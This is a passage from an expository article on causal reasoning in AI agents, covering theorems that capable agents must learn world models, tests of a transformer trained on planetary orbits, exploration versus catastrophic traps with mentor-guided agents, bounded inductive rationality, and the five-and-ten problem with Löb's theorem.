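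No pretrained causal network was best throughout. TabPFN, a network trained only for ordinary prediction, had the lowest error in three of the four versions when Jung and colleagues combined it with an explicit causal procedure. A doubly robust procedure worked best when the data recorded the confounder. CausalFM, a network trained for several kinds of causal problem, did best in the version with the lottery. Do-PFN and CausalPFN were at a disadvantage in some versions because they received the lottery and the noisy measurements as ordinary characteristics, with no indication of their role.

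The networks also failed in different ways when the simulated worlds changed. When Jung and colleagues reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome without changing the treatment effect, CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates didn't increase enough to match. On the job-training benchmark with the lower-earning survey, CausalPFN had the smallest error of any method, typically about $3,300 in the estimated effect on earnings, while Do-PFN's was about $9,000. CausalPFN's assumption of no unmeasured confounding is true of that benchmark, but CausalFM made the same assumption there and did slightly worse than Do-PFN, so other details of the simulations must also matter.

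Some newer methods let the user supply part of the missing knowledge. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes Use What You Know, a 2026 successor to Do-PFN that accepts partial information about which variables affect which. A doctor could specify, for example, that the treatment can't have affected how ill patients were before they received it.

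Other researchers use pretrained networks to make the predictions inside a doubly robust estimator. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) notes that estimators with this kind of correction keep their statistical guarantees, but that researchers must refit them for every dataset and question. It proves that a pretrained network can match their precision if it is trained on enough simulated datasets, and the number needed grows roughly with the square of the complexity of the simulated worlds.

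## Does learning to predict many cases produce a model of the world?

A causal model generates the training cases for the networks that learn from simulated worlds. An agent in the real world has no such model to learn from, but if it has to do well in enough different cases, it might acquire a model of the world anyway. It could then deduce what would happen in a case unlike any it had seen.

Memorising which things occur together is enough for good predictions only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a technician has noticed that pumps with a red label rarely break. The label predicts reliability because the factory puts it on the pumps it has oiled. If an apprentice sticks red labels on all the pumps, the technician will make bad predictions unless she knows that the oil prevents breakdowns and the label doesn't. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*,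 proved more generally that an agent that makes good decisions after every change of this kind must have learned what causes what.

### Ordering a spare pump

In their setting, an agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the world, which the decision doesn't affect. For example, the technician decides whether to order a spare pump. Ordering one doesn't affect whether the pump in use breaks. If that pump breaks, having ordered a spare is worth £400 more than not having ordered one. If it doesn't, the order wastes £100.

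Someone then intervenes on the world, perhaps by oiling every pump or by tossing a coin to decide which ones to oil. The agent knows what the intervention was but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The theorem applies to agents whose regret stays below some limit after every such intervention, including random mixtures of interventions.

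An observer who knows the payoffs can work out how pumps behave just by watching what the technician orders. Suppose she receives deliveries in which some pumps are oiled and the rest are already broken. She knows the proportions but can't tell which kind she has. When most of the pumps are broken she orders a spare, and when all of them are oiled she doesn't. Suppose she switches when eight-ninths are oiled. If she decides optimally, the two decisions must be equally good at that point. Writing p for the chance that an oiled pump breaks, the observer can solve

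8/9 × [400p − 100(1 − p)] + 1/9 × 400 = 0

and finds that p is 10 per cent. A similar experiment with unoiled pumps might give 30 per cent, which would show that oiling prevents breakdowns. If changing the labels while leaving the oil alone made no difference to p, the label would have no effect. Richens and Everitt go through the variables in this way, and recover the whole network of causes that influence the payoff, along with the probabilities.

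The observer can still estimate p if the technician's decisions are imperfect. If they can cost her up to £5 compared with the best ones, she might switch anywhere between 87.8 and 90 per cent, and the observer would know only that p lies between about 8.9 and 11.1 per cent. Allowing twice the loss would roughly double that range. In general, when the regret (the loss compared with the best decisions) is small, the observer's error grows in proportion to it, though the observer may miss very weak causes. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

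Like the causal hierarchy theorem, this result covers "almost all" cases. One exception is a factor that makes the payoff more variable without changing its average, because the best decision never depends on it.

The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could become so adaptable. If oil and red labels have always gone together, the technician's records fit a world in which the labels prevent breakdowns as well as they fit one in which the oil does. Richens and Everitt point out that no amount of training will make an agent adaptable if its training data don't determine the causes. So an agent can't learn to adapt without finding out what causes what.

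The conditions are also very demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including variables it never observes. Its decisions must also not affect the world, although *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that removes this restriction.

### A door that sticks

Most agents change the world by acting. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that move between states by choosing actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent always knows which state it is in. There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

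An observer gives the agent goals and watches what it does. Suppose a robot can push a door that sticks, and each push has a 30 per cent chance of opening it. The observer asks the robot to push the closed door 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, either at most r openings or more than r. If each goal requires a different first move, the observer can see which one the robot has chosen.

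When r is 29, the robot should choose "more than", because the door has a 54 per cent chance of opening more than 29 times. When r is 30, the robot should switch to "at most", which has a 55 per cent chance of being correct. The observer sees the robot switch at 30 and concludes that each push succeeds about 30 per cent of the time.

A much less competent robot would reveal almost as much. Suppose it achieves each goal at least half as often as the best possible robot would. It could make the wrong choice when r is between 28 and 31, where both goals are reasonably likely. But it must choose "more than" at 27 and "at most" at 32, because the wrong choice would succeed less than half as often as the right one. The observer's estimate would still be within about two percentage points of the truth.

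The general theorem uses two measures of competence. The depth n is the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the goals that the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far it falls short, so that it achieves each of these goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the observer can estimate it with an error of at most

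√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, this guarantees an error of at most about 9 percentage points at a depth of n = 101, and less than 1 point at n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must reveal accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a push broke the door one time in a thousand, the error at a depth of 101 could be six times the probability. An agent may therefore do well by the theorem's standard without learning about a rare disaster.

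Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action can choose well without an accurate model of the world. A robot that has to open a door at once needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. If pushing is more likely, it will push whether the probabilities are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices of this kind can't be used to usefully narrow down any of the probabilities.

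They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how much training they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, helps to explain this by proving a similar theorem for agents that are competent on average and may choose at random. In his version, deeper goals reduce only part of the error. The rest depends on the agent's average regret, presumably because an agent can have a good average while knowing nothing about a few actions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) deals with uneven competence by giving a separate guarantee for each transition between states.

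Other extensions cover agents that can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that these agents must also contain world models. Nayebi shows that such an agent's memory must distinguish past events that require different predictions, although good performance no longer guarantees that an observer can recover how the hidden parts of the world work.

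### Does the agent itself have a model?

The observer learns about the door from the robot's choices, so those choices must contain information about the door. But a machine could make the same choices by looking them up in an enormous table, without deducing anything. We could extract the probabilities from the table and use them to deduce what would happen in a new case, but the machine might be unable to answer a question that wasn't in the table. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

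A robot that did plan with these probabilities still couldn't answer every counterfactual question. If it pushed the door and the door stayed shut, it couldn't calculate exactly how likely pulling would have been to open it, just as a drug trial can't show how one patient would have fared without the drug. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities generally aren't enough to answer such questions. The robot would need a structural causal model, unless its world was deterministic.

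Success at every goal also does not require knowing every causal relationship. Richens and colleagues give the example of two features of the world, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action changes the pair, even if it doesn't know which feature affects the other. It would need to know that if someone intervened on X alone, so adapting to changes in the world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world.

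### A network that predicts orbits

The theorems assume competence at many tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether excellent prediction at one task is enough to produce a model of the world. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later discovered the force that explains them. The researchers compared their network to Kepler and asked whether it had also learned Newton's force.

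Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, each from a different solar system. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet stays where it is.

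According to Newton, a planet's future path depends on its state, which consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets for new tasks in which the answer was a simple function of this state, and trained a copy of the network further on each. A network that had organised its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for similar states. Instead, the network often gave different answers for very similar states, and it also often gave similar answers when the states were very different.

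Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. When they gave a simple method the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

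The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path, and the network could hardly have learned the mass from the orbits. One might therefore object that the force test was unfair. But the researchers gave the network the force at two moments in each test solar system. Only the distance changes within a system, so two examples should have helped a network that knew how force depends on distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

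A second experiment used Othello, a board game played on 64 squares. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one. Different boards can allow the same next moves, so training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish between them.

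An earlier study had suggested a more favourable answer. Richens and Everitt describe how, in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves. When Li's team altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when that board could not have come up in training. The two findings are compatible, because a network can use information about the board to choose a legal move and still not rely on that information when learning a different task.

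### Why the theorems and the experiment agree

The orbit network doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. It was trained only to predict what planets do when left alone. It never had to choose an action, and its training included no interventions, such as knocking a planet off course. In this respect it resembles the technician who relies on the labels, and its success doesn't guarantee that it has learned the causes.

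The researchers also use "world model" to mean different things. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the concept remains loosely defined. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is any sufficiently accurate estimate of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. By this definition, the orbit network comes close to having one, at least for undisturbed planets, because it predicts the next position well. Vafa and colleagues set a harder test, which required the network to organise what it had learned around the states used in Newtonian mechanics and to use those states for new tasks.

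The experiment therefore suggests that we may learn little about real systems from the theorems, though it doesn't refute them. Someone who saw only the near-perfect predictions might easily have assumed that the network had learned a model of gravity. The theorems would justify that conclusion only after tests on a wide range of interventions or long-term goals, and such tests are much harder to arrange.

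### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how it represented positions. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it had learned only a rough map of space and couldn't measure distances accurately enough to work out gravity.

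Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and they reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the positions during training. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force.

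Both networks can predict an undisturbed orbit, but they would answer counterfactual questions differently. Suppose a passing object had knocked a planet onto a new path, and we ask where the planet would be. Continuing the old ellipse gives the wrong answer, but someone who knows how the force depends on distance can calculate the new path from the planet's position and velocity just after the disturbance.

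This is good evidence that the design of a network can matter more than the amount of data. However, the researchers restricted the history because they already knew that predictions from Newton's laws require only the recent past. Their main test was also easier than the original one, since it used one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass. A network could do well on it without learning how the force depends on mass, and could not then predict what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

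### Counterfactual questions for language models

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, but the text describes far more than undisturbed orbits. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a planet's positions and the force at ten moments, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. Newer models have replaced all three, so we can't infer from this result what current models can do.

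*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that counterfactual reasoning still breaks down in language models. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers an explanation based on potential outcomes. To answer a counterfactual question, a model has to recognise what the question changes and then work out what follows. But its training data contain only what happened under the original conditions, so it learns to predict factual answers rather than counterfactual ones.

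That explanation seems too simple, because people often write about the outcomes of actions nobody took. A model's training text also includes reports of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and worked examples like the one about Joe's exam. A model could learn from these how to deduce an answer, but it could also learn just to repeat familiar answers.

These possibilities are hard to separate with a test. An examiner can grade a counterfactual answer only if something determines the right answer. If the question supplies the rules, as Joe's equations do, a good score shows that the language model can deduce answers from a world model it was given. If the answer depends on common knowledge, such as what fire does to a hand, the language model may have read it somewhere. A better test of whether it has acquired its own world model would be to run a new experiment after asking it to predict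 the result. This would test its predictions about interventions, but not its claims about what would have happened in past cases.

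## How can an agent learn the consequences of actions it does not take?

The clinic's doctors had treated some patients and not others, so its records included both. An agent that learns only from its own choices may have much less to compare. A commuter who always takes the motorway to work has records of hundreds of motorway journeys and none by the coast road, and she has no reason in those records to change her route.

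To choose between the roads, she still needs a prediction for each. An agent's counterfactual expectation for an action is the value the agent believes taking that action would yield. The agent has one for every action it considers, including those it rejects.

### Predictions that anyone could correct

Abram Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposed as a minimum standard that nobody should be able to correct these expectations systematically. Suppose the commuter expects the motorway to take 20 minutes and it takes 30. On the first day this is an ordinary mistake. If she still expects 20 minutes after a year of 30-minute journeys, anyone could improve her predictions by adding 10 minutes. To meet the standard, an agent that repeatedly takes an action in similar situations must come to expect the results it experiences.

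The standard comes from a simpler principle. If the commuter does take the motorway, then what would happen if she took it is what does happen. An agent that is still learning can't always predict this correctly, so Demski asks only that its errors not follow a pattern that someone could exploit with a reasonable amount of computation.

He illustrates the standard with an unfair game. Two players each lay down a coin, and the agent wins £1 if the coins match. Her opponent sees her coin first and always plays the opposite side, so she never wins. But after each loss she looks at his coin and concludes that she would have won by playing the other side. Before each round she doesn't know which side she will choose, so she values each at 50p. She refuses an offer of 25p to sit out, and keeps expecting 50p even though she always gets nothing.

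Her mistake is to hold the opponent's coin fixed although it depends on hers. With a structural causal model she would recompute it, as Joe's homework had to be recomputed when his programme time changed. Demski's standard detects the mistake without a model, because she expects 50p in every round and never gets it. One of his colleagues thinks such games are unfair to the agent and doesn't blame her beliefs. Demski's view seems better, since an agent who expected nothing from either side would take the 25p.

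("CDT" and "EDT" in his title are causal and evidential decision theory. If an agent keeps taking an action, its average result is also what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. For such actions, the standard therefore pushes the counterfactual expectation towards the conditional expectation.)

Demski calls it a major caveat that the standard doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent never takes. If the commuter never uses the coast road, she can believe it takes two hours or ends in a swamp, and no experience will contradict her. Nobody can win money by betting against her either, because a bet on how long the road takes her is void if she doesn't drive it.

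### A low estimate that lasts for ever

A slot machine with two arms shows how much such a belief can cost. The left arm pays 40p every time and the right arm 70p. An agent that has never played expects 40p from the left arm and 30p from the right, so it pulls the left arm every round. Each time it gets 40p, as it predicted. Every prediction it tests is correct, but after 1,000 rounds it has £300 less than if it had always pulled the right arm.

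An estimate that is too low can last because it keeps the agent from trying the action, but one that is too high leads the agent to evidence against it. If the agent expected 90p from the left arm and 80p from the right, it would pull the left arm, get less than it expected, and soon try the right arm.

An agent that reasons carefully with probabilities can still fail to learn the consequences of actions it doesn't take. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof by Leike and Hutter that an agent which makes the best possible choices given its initial beliefs may never learn to act well in the world it is in. This can happen if the agent believes it would lose too much by trying something else.

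### Leaving it to chance

Exploration means taking an action that doesn't look best, to learn what it leads to. The simplest method is to explore at random. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance in each round of pulling the arm it considers worse. It will take 100 rounds on average to first pull the right arm, and will then switch to it.

An agent that explores at random is also running a small randomised trial, so confounders such as the weather won't bias the commuter's comparison of the two roads.

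If the machine never changes, an agent that never stops exploring at random pulls every arm an unlimited number of times, so its estimates approach the true averages even if the payments vary from one pull to the next. The agent can explore less and less often, as long as it never stops completely. If the chance of exploring in round t is 1/t, for example, it can expect to explore only about 14 times in the first million rounds, and the share of rounds in which it pulls the best arm approaches 100 per cent.

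The guarantee can fail if the world changes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t may miss something that it could observe only at increasingly rare moments. Suppose the right arm pays a large sum only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's chances of exploring in those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average it will see the arm pay just once, however long it plays. Agents that can learn in any world a computer could simulate need to plan their experiments. One of them, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time.

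### The Scary Door Problem

All these methods eventually try every action, which is a bad idea if some actions are disastrous. In a thought experiment that Demski calls the Scary Door Problem, an agent thinks that doors of a certain shade of red might hide monsters that will destroy the universe if anyone disturbs them. It could learn little about whether they do by observing the doors from outside. If it knew that the doors were safe, it would sometimes have good reasons to open one.

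Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a door hides monsters. Opening a safe door would be worth £100, and it values everything that the monsters would destroy at £1 million, which is surely too little. Opening the door is then worth

0.999 × £100 − 0.001 × £1,000,000 = −£900,

to the nearest pound. By its own lights, the agent should leave the door shut. If there are no monsters, it will lose £100 each time it passes up the chance and will never discover its mistake.

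An agent that explores at random will discover the truth. If it has a 1 per cent chance of opening the door in each round, the probability that it opens it within 300 rounds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. Exploring less over time only delays this. If the chance in round t is instead 1/(t + 99), which starts at 1 per cent and falls, the probability that the door is still shut is 25 per cent after 300 rounds and 1 per cent after 10,000.

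No fixed schedule of random exploration avoids both problems. If the chances of exploring add up to infinity, the agent is certain to open the door eventually. If they add up to a finite number, it may never open the door, but it may also never pull the right arm of a harmless slot machine. An agent can't both be certain to learn what every action does and refuse actions it initially believes are too dangerous. If we design it to refuse them, its initial beliefs matter a great deal, because experience may never correct them.

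Demski's standard doesn't require anyone to open the door, since it applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking.

### Why the guarantee is worth less than it sounds

The monsters are an extreme case of a trap, an action whose bad consequences can't be undone, so the agent can't use anything it learns from it. Cohen and colleagues proved that traps are a problem for every agent with a sufficiently strong guarantee of learning. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its prospects eventually become as good as the best possible from its current position, in every world a computer could simulate. For any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or reach a point where it no longer has a real chance of causing it.

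If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent with no way to harm itself can't do much else either. They observe that mental hospitals recognize a pen as something a patient could use to harm himself.

The theorem assumes that the world does not offer the agent near-perfect rewards forever, because an agent that received them could reasonably stop exploring. Without such rewards, the agent has to keep exploring, because however much it has seen, the guarantee also covers some world that fits its experience and in which an action it has neglected leads to enormous rewards.

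The definition of success compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its current position, so an agent can satisfy the guarantee by ruining its prospects. Once the monsters have destroyed everything, every action is equally worthless, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues made the same assumption in their theorem about world models. The assumption is reasonable for a slot machine or a video game that restarts, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it can do more harm than most simplifying assumptions when it is wrong. An engineer who assumes the wrong kind of random noise usually gets slightly worse results, while an agent designed for a world without traps may walk into one.

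### Exploring only when it is worthwhile

In a later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski rejects forced exploration because an agent with access to a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. He prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

An agent can calculate this for the two-armed machine. Suppose its estimate of 30p for the right arm comes from a 20 per cent chance that the arm always pays 70p and an 80 per cent chance that it always pays 20p. Pulling the right arm once pays 10p less on average than pulling the left. But if the right arm does pay 70p, the agent can gain an extra 30p in every later round, so with n rounds to follow, the information is worth 0.2 × 30 × n = 6n pence. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if at least two more rounds will follow. For the red door,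 the same calculation includes the chance of losing everything, so the agent does not open it.

This method doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn. If the agent thought the right arm had only a 1 per cent chance of paying 70p and would otherwise pay 20p, trying it would cost 19.5p and the information would be worth 0.3p for each further round, so the experiment would be worthwhile only if more than 65 rounds remained. An agent that valued each round 10 per cent less than the one before would never try the right arm, however long the game lasted. The method also protects the agent only from dangers it suspects, so an agent wrongly convinced that red doors were safe would open one.

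The essay suggests two theorems that might be provable about such agents. The weaker would assume that there are no traps and that the agent is almost certain of this. The stronger would assume nothing about the agent's initial beliefs, and would show that only fear of traps can stop it from exploring enough. The stronger theorem would be more useful, because we could learn from it what a cautious agent can learn in a dangerous world. Demski had not proved either, and expected both to need further conditions, such as good feedback about how well the agent is doing.

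### Somebody who knows where the traps are

Adults tell children which mushrooms are poisonous, so children don't have to try them all. An artificial agent could rely on advice in the same way. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who can choose actions on its behalf. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that are guaranteed to try everything.

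Ebtekar and Cohen obtained stronger guarantees with a simpler idea, which they call golden handcuffs. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Suppose its rewards average 0.9 and L is 1,000. A new scheme could raise that average by at most 0.1. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the scheme would lead to −1,000 for ever, the expected loss is about 1, which outweighs the possible gain, so the agent stays with what it knows.

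The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, which means it no longer trusts its own plans. At step t, it also has a probability of 1/t^(1/3) of handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while. This probability is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own planning will not be the first thing to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event. "A red door opens" is easy to describe, so if the theorem's conditions hold, the agent won't open one until a mentor has done so. It is enough for the mentors to know some safe way to act, even if they don't recognise every danger.

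These guarantees depend on the mentors being safe. They also don't cover disasters that take a very long description to distinguish from ordinary events. The agent itself is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. Its caution can also make it miss large benefits. If a red door hides a cure for cancer and no mentor ever opens it, the agent won't either.

The mentor must also have learned about the danger somehow. People learned which mushrooms are poisonous because somebody ate one and others remembered. A mentor can't learn this way about a danger that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to give advice. Knowledge of such a danger has to come from something other than past instances of it.

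### A switch that nobody has thrown

An agent could work out the consequences of actions it does not take from knowledge of how things work. *Gears vs Behavior* describes a gearbox with a switch on top that disconnects the gears. Nobody has ever thrown the switch. Someone who has only recorded the output turning with the input will predict that it will keep doing so, which will be wrong once somebody throws the switch. If they could see inside the box, they could work out what the switch does without touching it.

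People avoid many traps by deducing the consequences of an action from what they know about the world. Nobody had to fire all of President Nixon's missiles to learn what his button would do. Engineers knew how it was wired, and physicists knew what the warheads would do from theory and from tests that did not start a war. Their knowledge came from cases they could survive. Other decisions need no experiment because the answer is obvious, such as whether to pick up a £5 note or a £10 note.

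Deduction can't solve the Scary Door Problem itself, because the problem is defined so that nothing the agent can observe helps much. Few real dangers are like that. A person who wonders what is behind a door can usually listen at it, read the building's plans or ask who built it.

### Rules that promise rewards

An agent that knows little about mechanisms still has to decide which ideas to test. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that it should test ideas whose predicted reward is higher than the reward it currently expects.

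Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines only the reward the agent actually gets. Most theories of such problems also assume that each rejected option would have given a definite reward, and they evaluate the agent by how much reward it missed. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to avoid that assumption.

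They use "hypothesis" for a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for following it. One hypothesis might be "pull the right arm and get 0.7". The agent considers a whole class of these, such as every rule that a computer could apply within a certain time. It also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get in each round. The agent is rational, in this theory, if it meets two requirements:

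1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Neither requirement is enough alone. An agent could satisfy the first by always estimating zero, and the second by always estimating 1, since that is the highest reward a hypothesis can predict. To satisfy both, it has to find options that yield high rewards.

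Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can hold an auction in every round to learn the consequences of actions it does not take. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward received. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so that none is permanently excluded.

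Suppose the two-armed machine pays 0.4 on the left and 0.7 on the right, and there are three hypotheses, each with 1 in its account.

| Recommendation | Promise | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 0.4 | Others outbid it |
| Right arm | 0.7 | Pays 0.7 and gets 0.7 back whenever it wins |
| Left arm | 0.9 | Pays up to 0.9 and gets 0.4 back whenever it wins |

The third hypothesis wins at first, but it loses money each time and soon can't bid more than 0.7. After that, it wins only when it has saved enough of its allowance. If the allowance is 1/t in round t, it wins fewer than 50 times in the first million rounds. In nearly all the other rounds, the agent pulls the right arm.

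The auction therefore prevents the pessimistic mistake that kept the earlier agent on the left arm. Even if most hypotheses underestimate the right arm's reward, the agent will test one that predicts it correctly, because that prediction is higher than the left arm's reward.

### What the theory guarantees

If one option in each round is certain to give at least a certain reward, and the agent can identify that option and amount quickly enough, then in the long run the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those guaranteed amounts. A similar result holds for options whose rewards are random, and for options whose rewards aren't random but that the agent lacks the computing power to predict.

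For example, one option might pay the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and another might pay 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly, but nobody could finish the calculation. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible. If an agent faces a long series of such choices and can't predict the digits better than chance, it will learn to take the certain payment when that payment is more than 0.5 and the digit when it is less.

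An agent always needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but only slightly more. The theory also applies when other players predict the agent's choice.

All these results describe the long run. They don't establish how many rounds the agent will need, or whether it will choose well in any particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent with limited computing power how best to solve every problem it might meet, so they settle for an agent that learns. They leave open whether a stronger version of the agent could also make its beliefs consistent with one another, and whether the theory can help people build better systems.

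The theory also provides little information about the reward a rejected option would have given. The agent must test hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects, but it may ignore those that predict less. If a third arm gave a reward of 0.5, the agent could keep getting 0.7 forever while some hypotheses predicted 0.1 for the third arm and others predicted 0.6. This doesn't matter if the agent only needs to choose well, but it still wouldn't know what the third arm would have given.

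Traps are a more serious problem. One hypothesis could be "open the red door and get 1". If the agent's estimates stay below 1 while the door is available, it must eventually test this hypothesis. The theory also considers only the reward in the current round, so a hypothesis that predicted 0.8 for opening the door would count as correct if the agent received 0.8 and the monsters arrived a minute later.

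## What goes wrong when an agent deduces the consequences of its own choice?

Deducing the consequences of an action is safer than trying the action, and it often works well. Joe's exam score was easy to deduce because the person predicting it was not part of the model. She could change his homework in the model and keep everything else the same. An agent thinking about its own choice is part of the world it is modelling, and if its model is good enough, it can deduce what it will do.

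An agent that deduces the consequences of its own choice can run into trouble even in a simple decision. Suppose a computer program that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it has proved from its own code that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" are both vacuously true. Neither helps the program to decide. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this as the five-and-ten problem.

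Conditional probabilities don't help either. The probability of getting $10, given that the program takes the $10 bill, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that the program takes the bill. Here that is 0/0, which is undefined.

The program also cannot use the closest possible world where its output is different, because a program with fixed code and fixed inputs gives the same output in every possible world. On the standard account, every counterfactual with an impossible condition is true. Williamson illustrates this in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with whales, which are by nature mammals. On this account, it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave exactly as they do.

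The program needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a deterministic computation, such as its own decision procedure, had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein concluded in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, and they were not sure that one was possible. Demski and Garrabrant still listed them as an open problem five years later.

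### How a program proves that it should take the $5

A program can run into this trouble without trying to predict itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that spends a long time searching for proofs about what taking each bill leads to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to more money than taking the $10 bill, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because the world pays out the value of whichever bill the program takes, so we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

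The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns systems of axioms that are strong enough for arithmetic and can therefore express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

□(□P → P) → □P.

This is surprising, because we would expect a sound system to be able to prove, for every sentence, that if the sentence is provable then it is true. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only for sentences it can already prove. The logician Graham Priest sets out the argument in Inference (2021), using a sentence, L, that means "if L is provable, then P".

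1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable.
2. From L and the fact that L is provable, P follows, so P is provable too.
3. We are assuming that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". So P is true.
4. We have now shown that if L is provable, then P. That is what L means, so we have proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, P is true. The system can carry out all of this reasoning, so it can prove P.

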